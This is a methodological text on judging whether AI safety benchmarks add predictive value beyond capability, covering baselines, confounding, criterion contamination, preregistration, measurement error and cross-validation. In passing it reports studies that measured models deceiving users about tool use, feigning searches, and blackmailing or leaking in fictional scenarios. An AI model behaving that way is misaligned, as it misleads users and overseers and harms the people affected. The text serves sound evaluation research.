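Adding every candidate covariate is risky. If the 60 models come from 12 developers, the evaluator needs 11 columns to represent the developer. Even if the developer labels were meaningless, those columns would raise the capability baseline's in-sample R² by almost 10 percentage points on average. Also, if a covariate measures the rival explanation poorly, adjusting for it removes only part of that explanation, as the next section discusses.

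The covariate evaluators most easily overlook is the previous version's result. Williams and colleagues used simulation to forecast GPT-5.4's rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to deceiving users about tool use. Their baseline assumed that each rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The simulation had the better log score in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on average (p = 0.66). The baseline was hard to beat because many of the rates had barely changed. The simulation came closer than the baseline in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

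This side-by-side comparison, like the baselined probing that Hewitt and colleagues criticised, does not test incremental value. An evaluator could use both forecasts by multiplying the old model's deployment rate by the proportional change that the simulation predicts. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4. Applying that ratio to GPT-5.2's real rate of 17.8 gives 31, compared with a real rate of 39 for GPT-5.4.

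Williams and colleagues list these figures for nine categories of disallowed content. The typical error (the geometric mean) is a factor of 1.64 for the old rate, 1.48 for the simulation and 1.39 for the combination. This calculation was made after the fact from nine categories in one release, and it leaves out the simulation's worst failure, a 21-fold underestimate of how often the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It still suggests that the simulation has some incremental value, even though the simulation failed to beat the old rate by itself.

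Scores that an evaluator already has for the same model can also serve as a baseline. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted models' missing benchmark scores from a few known ones, using data only from models released earlier. For GPT-4.1, the median error on the remaining scores was 7.3 points with one known score and 2.4 points with ten. An evaluator who can predict a new benchmark's result that closely has less reason to run it, although the small part of the result that the known scores don't predict might still relate to the target.

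A weak baseline makes a metric look better than it is. *Peri-Diagnostic D-Dimer-to-Albumin Ratio and Intensive Care Unit Admission in Pulmonary Embolism* examined a score that divides a patient's D-dimer level by that of albumin, a common blood protein. The ratio predicted admission to intensive care with an AUC of 0.788, compared with 0.743 for albumin, but D-dimer alone reached 0.785. Albumin varied so little between patients that the ratio and D-dimer had a rank correlation of 0.995. The baseline for a safety index built from existing scores should therefore include those scores.

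A typing error can weaken a baseline. Williams and colleagues had one of 20 entries wrong, listing GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With this error, the simulation beat the old rates on average (p = 0.20), but after the correction it did slightly worse than the old rates.

### Keeping, refitting or rebuilding an existing model

Often a prediction formula that combines the baseline covariates already exists. The evaluator can keep the formula as it is, estimate new weights for the same covariates, or choose the covariates afresh. Schuit, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, compared these approaches when adding the D-dimer test to an existing model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a clot that usually forms in the leg.

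| Approach | Question it answers | Gain in AUC from D-dimer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old weights | Does the test help people who use the formula as it stands? | 0.085 (−0.012 to 0.18) |
| Estimate new weights | Does the test help once the old covariates fit these patients as well as they can? | 0.082 (−0.012 to 0.18) |
| Choose covariates afresh | How much better is the best model that may use the test than the best one that may not? | 0.080 (−0.015 to 0.17) |

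The gain from a new test shrinks as the baseline fits the new patients better. A formula developed elsewhere has weights that suit other patients, so a new test can improve predictions by compensating for the misfit. When the evaluator selects a new set of covariates, the new test may also replace one of the original covariates. The differences here are small relative to their intervals, all of which include zero, so the study provides stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

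An old formula can fit very badly. At the same symposium, Everett and colleagues reported a trial in which doctors used a 1993 model to estimate the probability of coronary artery disease. Under the guideline, patients with estimates above 60% went straight to an invasive scan, but only 28% of them had the disease. Schuit and colleagues allow simple rescaling even when the evaluator keeps the old formula. Rescaling would correct a uniform overestimate like this one, but not weights that are wrong relative to one another.

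Formulas for language models probably go out of date faster. A formula fitted to the models of 2024 might give a large weight to model size, because small models then often complied with disguised requests. If newer small models refuse such requests, the formula underrates those models. A refusal benchmark would then improve the forecasts mainly by correcting the outdated weight, which the evaluator could have done without running the benchmark.

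Schuit and colleagues note that methodologists have recommended measuring what a new predictor adds by estimating new weights for the old covariates. That is a sensible default, though with only 60 models she can't estimate many weights well. Keeping the old formula is the right choice if its users will go on using it unchanged, because the metric has to improve their forecasts.

### Whether to adjust for capability

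General capability is the most contested covariate. Including it keeps a developer from presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. But capability may also be part of what makes a model dangerous, in which case adjusting for it removes some of that danger from the analysis.

The disagreement is about causes. A confounder is a common cause of two things, and it makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. A mediator is a link in a causal chain from one to the other. Suppose the metric is a test of programming knowledge and the target is the damage from cyberattacks that people carry out with the model's help. Suppose also that, as in case (a) of the last section, the correlations are 0.75 between the test and capability, 0.80 between capability and damage, and 0.60 between the test and damage.

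In one account, capability is a confounder, because more capable models know more about programming and are better at planning attacks, but the programming knowledge itself does not contribute to the damage. In the other account, programming knowledge makes a model more capable in general, and that capability makes its attacks succeed, so capability is a mediator. If the relationships are linear, both accounts imply a correlation of 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 between the test and the damage, and a partial correlation of zero after adjusting for capability. The evaluator therefore cannot determine from these three correlations which account is true.

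Whether capability is a mediator or a confounder doesn't matter for prediction. In either case, an evaluator who knows the models' capability gains nothing from the programming test, and her forecasts are equally good, provided that the three quantities are related in the same way in new models as in old ones. But the distinction matters a great deal for interpreting the result. Suppose a developer considers removing programming material from the training data, which would lower programming knowledge by one standard deviation. If capability is a mediator, the damage falls by 0.60 standard deviations, but if it is a confounder, the damage does not change. A reader who took the adjusted result of zero as proof that programming knowledge is harmless could be badly wrong.

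The role of capability also varies with the target. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. Capability had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks across 20 models, and of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios across 21 models, so the more capable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the sample to 40 models, but they could not rule out that the change was due to chance. They say that none of these patterns is evidence of causation, and that tests of static knowledge may miss the skills an agent needs.

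Some safety scores depend on capability by design. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks that Wang and colleagues also used, gives a model a safer score if it attempts a task and fails, so an incompetent model can look safe. Incompetence would also make the model less dangerous in deployment. An evaluator who wants to predict how much harm a model will do should therefore keep the information about capability in her forecast.

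The answer depends on what she wants to claim. To forecast harm, she should include any capability scores she has in the baseline, since they may improve the combined forecast. To claim that a benchmark measures something other than capability, she has to adjust for capability. If she wants to claim that a training method makes models safer, even the adjusted figure may mislead, because the method might work partly by improving the model's understanding of requests. She could test that claim better by training two copies of the same base model, one with the method and one without, and comparing their behaviour.

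### Criterion contamination

Criterion contamination is a link between metric and target that comes from how they were measured rather than what they measure. The shared rating method in Campbell and Fiske's classroom data is an early example. Contamination is a particular problem for tests of incremental value because adjusting for the baseline usually doesn't remove it. A shared measurement error is unrelated to capability or release date, so the analysis counts it as new information.

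The simplest way for a metric to correlate with an unrelated target is for both to be scored on the same run. Suppose the two measure unrelated properties, but luck accounts for 20% of the variance of each. They correlate at 0.20 if they come from the same run and share the same luck, and not at all if they come from separate runs. If the metric is also unrelated to capability, the shared luck lets it add four percentage points of explained variance to a capability baseline, about ten times what the refusal benchmark contributed. The evaluator can prevent this by measuring the target on separate runs. If she has several runs of each model, she can also measure how much sharing a run inflates the correlation, by comparing the correlation within runs with the correlation between the metric from one run and the target from another.

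Using the same judge for the metric and the target produces a similar link. Williams and colleagues used the same GPT-5 graders on simulated and real conversations. This suits their purpose of forecasting the rates those graders would later report. It gives less assurance about actual harm, because a grader that misses a deception in simulation will probably miss it in deployment too. The evaluator can use a different judge for the target, or have people label a random sample of it. Wang and colleagues regraded their misalignment results with an independent model, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.97. That rules out most errors peculiar to one grader, but not errors that language models share.

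The benchmark and the deployment data can also share prompts, because users copy requests from public benchmarks and developers build benchmarks from their own deployment logs. A model that has learned to refuse those exact requests will then do well on both measures. An evaluator can take the benchmark prompts and the deployment data from different periods and remove near-duplicates. Repeating the analysis with the near-duplicates included shows how much they affected the result.

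Knowing one result can also bias whoever produces the other. Reviewers who have seen a model's high benchmark score may be lenient when they label its deployment record, and a judge who knows that an agent's work failed may find fault with its reasoning. To prevent this, the evaluator can hide the benchmark score from the reviewers and the outcome from the judge. To measure the effect, the evaluator can have the same judge score the same cases with and without the outcome. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for coding agents. Telling the judge the result of a visible check raised its AUC from 0.728 to 0.831 on a target that the judge never saw.

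Finally, the metric and the target may be two tests of the same behaviour. For example, AgentHarm and jailbreak tests both score compliance with harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues treat the correlation between them as convergent evidence. The agreement may be real, but it does not show that either test predicts what happens outside testing. Changing the judge or the prompts will not fix this. The evaluator needs a target further from the test, such as deployment records. Otherwise, she should claim only that the two tests agree.

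### Declaring the choices before seeing the outcomes

Each of these choices has more than one defensible option, so an evaluator has many chances to find the answer she hopes for. Two possible targets, three baselines and three ways of handling an existing model make 18 analyses. If the metric is useless and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, 18 independent analyses would have a 60% chance of producing at least one. These analyses overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Writing the choices down before anyone sees the outcomes prevents the evaluator from choosing an analysis for its result.

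Williams and colleagues set a good example. On 6 March 2026, they registered their forecasts, categories, baselines, scoring rule and statistical test, along with a measurement window from 7 to 21 days after release. The window matters because rates also drift during a deployment. In the median category, they varied more within one deployment than between neighbouring ones. On 20 April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes, they filed an amendment with new forecasts from an improved simulation. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors, including the mistyped rate, and published the results from all three stages.

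The comparison with OpenAI's older evaluations, which use prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, gave p-values of 0.13, 0.006 and 0.047 at the three stages. Wang and colleagues say that the last should not count as confirmatory, even though it is below 0.05. They wrote down their plans before each stage, but nobody independently timestamped the notes, and they planned the later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call all of their analyses exploratory.

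The evaluator in the running example has already seen the deployment records of her 60 models. She can use those models to fit her predictors, but a declaration written now can only cover models whose records she has not seen. It might contain the following:

| Item | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Claim | The refusal score improves forecasts of the deployment record for someone who must advise on release |
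| Population | Chat models that developers release to the public in the next 12 months, excluding coding agents |
| Unit of analysis | One model version, with versions from the same developer forming a cluster |
| Target | The share of harmful requests with which the model complies, in a random sample of conversations from days 7 to 21 after release |
| Metric | The share of the 500 benchmark requests that the model refuses, from a single run that ends before release |
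| Operational baseline | The previous version's deployment record, the capability composite and the release date |
| Explanatory baseline | The capability composite, the release date and the developer; a gain near zero will not count as evidence that capability is harmless |
| Fitting | Estimate the weights on the 60 existing models, with and without the refusal score, then freeze both formulas |
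| Criterion for success | The refusal score lowers the mean squared error on the new models by at least 5% relative to the operational baseline; the report also gives the sign of its weight |
| Contamination | Human reviewers label the target without seeing benchmark scores, after software removes requests that match benchmark prompts |
| Missing data | A model with no previous version receives its developer's average record, or the overall average if the developer is new; a model with fewer than 1,000 harmful requests in the sample drops out |
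| Amendments | The evaluator dates each change and states whether she had seen any outcomes when she made it |

The 5% threshold is a judgement about what would justify the cost of running the benchmark, and another evaluator might reasonably choose a different one. She should also store the declaration with a registry that records the date, so that readers can check when she wrote it.

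## What measurement error in the baseline does to the result

The evaluator's declaration lists a capability composite among the baseline covariates, but a composite is only a score, and it depends on the choice of benchmarks, the wording of the prompts and the format of the answers. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice benchmark. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, and lost by 16.6 points when it contained two.

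Adjusting for a noisy measure of capability removes only part of capability's influence. Suppose two models have the same composite score, but one refuses more harmful requests. If more capable models refuse more, that model is probably the more capable of the two, and its composite score is too low. The refusal benchmark will then improve the evaluator's forecasts even if it measures only capability.

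### Three noisy measures of the same thing

Suppose that the benchmark, the composite and the deployment record each correlate at 0.80 with true capability and have nothing else in common. A correlation of that size is realistic. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites an analysis of 591 language models in which benchmarks had an average loading (roughly, correlation) of 0.81 on one general factor.

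Any two of the three scores then correlate at 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. By the earlier formulas, the partial correlation between benchmark and deployment record is (0.64 − 0.64²) / (1 − 0.64²), or 0.39, and ΔR² is 0.09. With about 50 models, the evaluator has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. She might well conclude that the benchmark measures something besides capability, even though the example assumes it does not.

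The algebra shows where the gain comes from. If the metric, baseline and target correlate with capability at s, b and y, the surplus is:

r_SY − r_SB × r_BY = s × y − (s × b) × (b × y) = s × y × (1 − b²)

b² is the baseline's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from capability. The surplus is zero only if that share is 1 or if the metric or target is unrelated to capability. In the example, the composite's reliability is 0.64, so the surplus is 0.64 × 0.36, or 0.23. If the composite correlated with capability at 0.95 instead, the surplus would be 0.06 and ΔR² would be about 0.009, a tenth of its previous size.

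### How often adjustment gives a false positive

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, calculated how often this kind of error occurs. In their introductory example, which simulates 120 summer days, ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths correlate at 0.49 because hot weather increases both. Adjusting for recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, reduces it only to 0.33, which is still highly significant. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, adjusting for the ratings left a spurious association 92% of the time.

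They then derived the error rates for a range of conditions. In each row below, the confounder fully explains the association between predictor and outcome, so a correct test would give a false positive 5% of the time. The predictor and the measured confounder have the same reliability.

| Sample size | Confounder's correlation with predictor and outcome | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
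|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

All else equal, the error rate rises with the sample size, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect any association, including one that comes from poor measurement of the confounder. It also rises with the strength of the confounding. The rate usually peaks when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7, because at very low reliability the noise hides every association, and at very high reliability adjusting for the confounder works.

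Reporting effect sizes instead of significance tests does not avoid the problem. In one of their calculations, the true partial correlation is 0.01, the reliabilities are 0.4 and the sample size is 100. The average estimate is 0.22, and 95% of estimates fall between 0.02 and 0.40, a range that excludes the true value.

Measurement error can also make two scores each predict the outcome after adjustment for the other, even when both measure the same trait. Averaging two noisy measures of a trait gives a better measure of it, so a regression will give weight to both. Researchers sometimes wrongly take this result as proof that the scores measure different things. Westfall and Yarkoni found that with reliabilities of 0.8, a correlation of 0.5 between trait and outcome, and 300 cases, researchers would wrongly find two distinct traits more than 65% of the time.

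### What the increment does and does not show

The ice cream result is an error only if the researcher draws a conclusion about temperature. Someone who had only the heat ratings would forecast swimming pool deaths better by also using ice cream sales. Similarly, the nine points of explained variance in the 0.8 example are a real gain for an evaluator who has only that composite.

However, the gain does not show that the benchmark measures something other than capability. In the example, training a model to refuse more of the benchmark's requests without changing its capability would not improve its deployment record.

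Collecting more models doesn't correct the wrong interpretation. A typical 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation runs from 0.15 to 0.59 with 60 models, and from 0.32 to 0.46 with 600. The estimate converges on 0.39, which is the correct value after adjusting for the composite, but the correct value after adjusting for capability itself is zero.

This is another reason to keep the operational and explanatory baselines separate. For an operational claim, the evaluator should not correct for noise in the baseline, because the forecaster will have the same noisy composite. The corrections below are for explanatory claims.

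### Noise that hides a real increment

Noise in the metric or target has the opposite effect. If the noise in two scores is unrelated, the correlation between the scores equals the correlation between the underlying quantities multiplied by the square root of the product of the scores' reliabilities. Statisticians call this reduction "attenuation."

In case (b) of the earlier table, the metric added 12 percentage points to the baseline. Suppose the correlations in that case describe noise-free measurements, but the evaluator runs so few requests that the metric's reliability is only 0.5. The metric's correlations with the target and the baseline fall from 0.60 and 0.50 to 0.42 and 0.35, and the gain falls to 5.1 points. If she also estimates each deployment record from a small sample of conversations, with a reliability of 0.5, the gain halves to 2.6 points. She would need about 250 models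 to detect that gain with 80% power, compared with about 40 without the noise.

A result near zero is therefore weak evidence against a metric if the evaluator measured the metric or the target badly. But if she can run only a noisy version of the benchmark, she will get only the smaller gain in practice. Noise in the target instead makes her forecasts look worse than they are, because she is scoring them against a poor estimate of each model's true compliance rate.

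### Measuring capability better

The most direct remedy is a better baseline. If each capability test correlates at 0.80 with capability and the tests' errors are independent, averaging several of them removes most of the false increment:

| Capability tests averaged | Correlation of the average with capability | ΔR² from the metric | Models needed for an 80% chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
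| 1 | 0.800 | 0.090 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.883 | 0.039 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.948 | 0.010 | 340 |
| 10 | 0.973 | 0.003 | 1,050 |

Making one test longer helps much less. At an accuracy of 70%, a 500-question test has a sampling error of about two percentage points. If models' true scores on questions of that kind have a standard deviation of ten points, they account for about 96% of the variance in measured scores. Such a test can still correlate with general capability at only 0.80, because it covers one subject in one format, and adding questions of the same kind doesn't change that.

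The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 53 models ranked on different capability and safety benchmarks, and tested whether two benchmarks correlate more highly when they share a subject, such as reasoning or refusal, or a scoring method. When they separated benchmarks graded by a language model from all others, a shared scoring method strongly predicted higher correlations and a shared subject did not. If half of each test's error variance in the table were common to all the tests, averaging any number of them would leave more error than averaging two tests with independent errors. An evaluator should therefore choose capability tests with different formats and graders.

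Adjusting for many covariates can still leave a false association. Press (2025), in *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research*, used a US survey of 56,705 people to test a deliberately implausible hypothesis, that drinking alcohol directly leads people to misuse inhalants such as spray paint. After he adjusted for more than 20 variables, including income, health and use of other drugs, drinking was still significantly associated with misuse of three of the 11 inhalants. He also simulated surveys in which every answer reflects one hidden trait and no answer affects another. Doubling the number of predictors only halved the false association.

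### Correcting for known reliability

If the evaluator knows the composite's reliability, ρ, she can correct the surplus directly:

corrected surplus = r_SY − (r_SB × r_BY) / ρ

In the 0.8 example this gives 0.64 − 0.4096 / 0.64, which is zero, as it should be. The formula assumes that the composite's errors are unrelated to the metric and the target, which a shared grader would violate.

She can usually only guess the baseline's reliability. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed values to see where the conclusion changes. With one baseline covariate, the surplus disappears at a break-even reliability of r_SB × r_BY / r_SY. For the original refusal benchmark, which correlates with capability at 0.80, this is 0.56 / 0.60, or 0.93. At any lower reliability, the corrected association is negative. For the version that correlates with capability at only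 0.50, the break-even reliability is 0.58, so its eight-point gain is much harder to attribute to measurement error.

The agreement between existing capability measures suggests which reliabilities are plausible. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimated a single capability score for each model. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with an index from the research organisation Epoch AI across 504 models, and of 0.70 with human preferences on the comparison site LMArena across 69. If two measures are equally good and have independent errors, the correlation between them equals their reliability. The figure of 0.93 may be too high if the two scores rely on some of the same benchmark results, and 0.70 may be too low because people's preferences also depend on style. The eight-point gain stays positive at either reliability, but the 0.4-point gain falls to about zero at 0.93 and is negative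 at 0.70.

The same kind of correction can undo attenuation. To estimate the correlation between two underlying quantities, a researcher divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that this correction is exact for ordinary correlations but approximate for rank correlations, and that low reliabilities make the estimate more uncertain.

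The correction can fail badly when the reliabilities are rough estimates. Li and Ni applied it to two scores of how difficult training images are for a neural network. Within 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value, which is impossible for a true correlation. They propose correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. In simulations with 50 cases and reliabilities of 0.2, this rule left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time. With 500 cases, it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. The failure is specific to small samples with low reliability, so a good capability composite is at less risk than a short safety test.

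### Latent-variable models

A latent-variable model estimates the reliabilities and the associations together. The evaluator enters several capability tests separately, and the model treats each as a noisy indicator of an unobserved capability. She then tests whether the refusal benchmark is related to the deployment record after accounting for that capability.

Westfall and Yarkoni demonstrated the method with two personality questionnaires that 604 people had completed. Both questionnaires measure extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, and psychologists regard the two versions of each trait as essentially the same. In ordinary regressions, the two versions still appeared to contribute separately to predicting many of 60 kinds of behaviour. In latent-variable models they almost never did, as the theory predicts.

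The method needs many more cases than an ordinary regression. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a predictor that overlaps heavily with the covariate and has a true partial correlation of 0.3 with the outcome. Reaching 80% power took about 80 cases when the covariate had no measurement error, 180 when its reliability was 0.8, and 1,200 when it was 0.4. With a true partial correlation of 0.1, it took about 1,600 cases even at a reliability of 0.8. An evaluator with 60 models is unlikely to get a clear answer unless the metric's separate contribution is large.

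Another difficulty is that a general factor estimated from language models' benchmark scores may largely reflect the models' size. Kearns built a statistical model in which each latent capability depends on the logarithm of the number of parameters, and each benchmark score depends on the capabilities plus its own measurement error. He fitted it to the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Including size improved the measures of fit that penalise complexity, but fit without that penalty was slightly worse.

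Kearns also tested how well the estimated capabilities predicted results on a task left out of the fitting. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that ignores measurement error, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.64). The data contain no safety benchmarks, so the work offers the evaluator a way to set up her problem but no evidence about her metric.

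One of his preliminary results also shows why size is a poor substitute for capability. The average correlation between the 19 tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that size predicts. Models of the same size can differ greatly in their training, so adjusting for size probably leaves much of general capability in the scores.

### Comparing the metric with a second capability test

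A simpler check is to add another capability test to the baseline instead of the safety metric and measure the gain. In the 0.8 example, a second capability test adds nine percentage points, exactly as much as the refusal benchmark. If a safety metric adds no more than an ordinary capability test does, the evaluator has no good reason to attribute its contribution to safety. She can repeat the check with several capability tests, one at a time, to get a range of gains for comparison.

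Equal gains do not prove that the metric measures capability, because a metric that is unrelated to capability but correlates with the target at 0.30 also adds nine points. A researcher can distinguish these cases by adding the metric after the second capability test. An unrelated metric still adds nine points, whereas a third noisy measure of capability adds only four. With 60 models, the estimates will often be too imprecise to distinguish these gains, and if the capability tests share a format, the second will look less useful than it should.

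Desai and colleagues made a related comparison using answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers in two ways, giving each model either one ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. Separate abilities raised the AUC by only 0.012 on average for pairs of capability benchmarks. The gain was also 0.012 when they paired an ethics benchmark with a capability benchmark, so by this measure the ethics benchmarks behaved like additional capability tests. The gain was 0.062 when they paired refusal benchmarks with benchmarks of over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests. These comparisons involve no outside target, so they are evidence about discriminant validity rather than incremental validity.

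## Testing incremental value on unseen data

To estimate incremental value, an evaluator fits two forecasts of the deployment record, one with the refusal score and one without it, and compares how well they predict the records of AI models she left out of the fitting. The forecasts are nested, meaning that the larger one uses everything in the smaller one plus the refusal score. The comparison is simple to run, but it can easily mislead with only a few dozen related AI models, and statisticians disagree about how to test the result.

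### Cross-validation with nested models

The usual method is cross-validation, in which every case takes a turn as unseen data:

1. Divide the 60 models into six groups of ten, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside. On the other 50 models, fit one regression that predicts the deployment record from the baseline covariates, and another that also uses the refusal score.
3. Predict the ten held-out models with both regressions.
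4. For each held-out model, subtract the larger regression's squared error from the smaller one's. A positive difference means that the refusal score improved that forecast.
5. Repeat with the other folds, so that each model is in the held-out fold once.
6. Average the 60 differences and report the mean gain with an interval.

Suppose one held-out model complied with 12 of every 1,000 harmful requests. The baseline forecast was 18, and the forecast with the refusal score was 15. Adding the score reduced the squared error from 36 to 9, a gain of 27. A second model complied with 20, and the forecasts were 19 without the score and 23 with it. The squared error rose from 1 to 9, a gain of −8. The mean gain is 9.5. Dividing it by the variance of the compliance rates puts it on the scale of R². Unlike the in-sample ΔR², the result can be negative.

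For a yes-or-no target, the evaluator can take the difference in log scores instead. The AUC has no value for a single case, so she has to compute it for a whole fold or for all the held-out predictions together.

The result also depends on which models happen to share a fold. Averaging over several random divisions can reduce this dependence, but it doesn't increase the number of models.

### Keeping every choice inside the training folds

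The held-out models stand in for future releases, so no part of the fitting procedure should use their data. If the evaluator standardises the benchmark scores, she should compute the mean and standard deviation from the training folds and apply them unchanged to the held-out fold. She should also use only the training folds to decide how to fill in missing values, tune a flexible predictor and choose variables.

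Breaking this rule usually does little damage in standardisation but can do a lot in selection. Suppose the evaluator has 20 refusal benchmarks, all useless, and keeps the one with the strongest adjusted association among all 60 models. Its partial correlation will typically be about 0.27 by luck alone. If she then cross-validates only that benchmark, it will appear to reduce squared error by about 4%, close to the 5% she declared she would require. If she had instead repeated the selection within each set of training folds, the false gain would have disappeared, because a benchmark that fits the training models by luck does not predict the held-out ones.

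Garcia, Britton and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Learning Assessment of the Predictive Value of Inflammatory Biomarkers for Cognitive Impairment*, followed most of these rules with 165 older adults in Panama, 96 of whom had cognitive impairment. Their baseline was age, sex, education and income. They tested 18 blood markers of inflammation, splitting each into high and low at a threshold chosen within the training folds, and ran ten-fold cross-validation 30 times. Adding I-309 to the baseline raised the AUC from 0.630 to 0.740. TNF-α had been higher in the impaired group in an earlier study of the cohort (p = 0.012), but adding it lowered the AUC by 0.001.

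Garcia and colleagues named I-309 as their primary hypothesis before running the analysis, partly because an earlier study had found it associated with impairment in the same cohort. Cross-validation therefore did not fully cover the choice of marker. They also cite outside evidence for I-309, and it usually remained significant after correction for testing 18 markers. They present it as a candidate that still needs testing in other patients.

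Useful results to report from the folds are the mean gain from each added measure, its standard deviation and the share of folds that improved. Wang and Sharma (2026) reported all three over 25 folds in *AI-Assisted Economic Measurement from Survey Instruments*, where they predicted whether US public employees would accept a hypothetical change of pension plan. Adding a measure of length of service raised the AUC by 0.114 on average and improved it in every fold. Adding a measure of how generous employees thought their current plan was changed the AUC by −0.003 on average and improved it in 40% of folds. The share of improved folds describes stability well, but 25 improved folds are not 25 independent confirmations, because the folds reuse the same respondents.

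### Why an added metric can make forecasts worse

The evaluator has to estimate the metric's weight from limited data, and the error in that estimate affects every forecast. If the metric adds little information, this error can make the forecasts worse than they would be without the metric.

Least squares with normally distributed predictors has an exact formula for this cost. Suppose that the true relationship is linear and that its errors have variance σ². The evaluator fits an intercept and p weights to n training cases. Her expected squared error on a new case is:

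σ² × (1 + 1/n) × (n − 2) / (n − p − 2)

This expression combines three sources of error. The new case's own noise contributes σ², and the error in the estimated average contributes σ²/n. The rest comes from errors in the weights, which matter more when the new case's predictors are far from the training average. If the predictors have covariance matrix Σ, the new case's distance from that average has covariance (1 + 1/n)Σ. The inverse of the training data's scatter matrix averages Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 2). Multiplying these two matrices, summing the p diagonal entries and scaling by σ² gives σ²(1 + 1/n) × p/(n − p − 2). Adding the three parts gives the formula.

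Adding a metric lowers σ² by a factor of 1 − r², where r is its partial correlation with the target, and raises p by one. If p now stands for the number of baseline covariates alone, the new expected error divided by the old one is:

(1 − r²) × (n − p − 2) / (n − p − 3)

The metric therefore lowers the expected error only if r² is greater than 1/(n − p − 2). With 20 models and one baseline covariate, r² has to exceed 1/17, which requires a partial correlation above about 0.24. A useless metric would raise the expected squared error by about 6%.

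With 60 training models, adding a benchmark lowers the expected error only if its partial correlation with the deployment record exceeds 0.13. The original refusal benchmark has a partial correlation of 0.09 after adjustment for capability, so adding it would raise the expected error by about 0.9%, even though it contains new information. The evaluator would need about 120 training models for the benchmark to start helping. The version that correlates with capability at only 0.50 has a partial correlation of 0.40, and adding it would lower the expected error by about 15%.

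Cross-validation fits each regression to fewer models than the evaluator will finally use, so it slightly overstates the prediction error that comes from estimating the weights. She can reduce this error with a method such as ridge regression, which shrinks the weights towards zero, as long as she chooses the amount of shrinkage using only the training folds.

The Panama data contain several likely examples of the same effect. Adding income to age, sex and education lowered the AUC from 0.642 to 0.630, and most of the 18 markers lowered it further. C-reactive protein, a common marker of inflammation, lowered it by 0.019.

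### Is a test of the coefficient enough?

Vickers and colleagues would test a new predictor only once, through its coefficient, because it can add information only if it is associated with the outcome after adjusting for the existing predictors. A test of the change in AUC addresses the same hypothesis, so requiring both tests to be significant only makes it harder to detect a useful predictor.

They suspect that the usual AUC test did badly in their simulations because fitting and testing on the same patients inflates both AUCs by strongly correlated amounts. The test also loses power as the baseline gets better. Its power to detect a moderately useful marker fell from about 20% to about 10% as the baseline predictor went from useless to moderately strong, while the coefficient test's power stayed at about 60%. The AUC test would therefore be especially likely to miss what a safety metric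 adds to a good capability composite.

Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, replied that the problem was how Vickers and colleagues had used DeLong's test, which divides the difference between two AUCs by its standard error. The test assumes that both predictors are already fixed and that the test cases played no part in fitting them. When Chen and colleagues simulated those conditions, the false-positive rate was close to the intended 5%.

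They also found a weakness in the coefficient tests. In one simulation, they added a useless marker to 15 existing ones:

| Patients | Likelihood-ratio test | Wald test | F test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10.3% | 7.8% | 5.0% |
| 180 (60 with the condition) | 6.7% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| 960 | 5.5% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

The figures are false-positive rates. The first two tests are standard for logistic regression and rely on large samples, whereas the F test is exact at any sample size if the markers are normally distributed. An evaluator with 60 models and a yes-or-no target should therefore be careful about using logistic regression with many covariates.

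Much of the disagreement arises because the tests address different questions. Chen and colleagues distinguish the performance a predictor would reach with unlimited training data from the performance of a particular fitted formula. Coefficient tests assess the first, and DeLong's test on independent cases assesses the second. Adding the original refusal benchmark would improve forecasts with unlimited training data but would probably worsen a formula fitted to 60 models, so the two tests could produce different results and both be correct.

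Vickers and colleagues are right that testing the same hypothesis twice is wasteful, and the coefficient test is the more powerful way to look for information. But that test does not measure how much forecasts improve, or establish that the relationship holds for next year's models or for a developer outside the sample. They do not claim that it does, and their last proposed step is to examine the effect on decisions.

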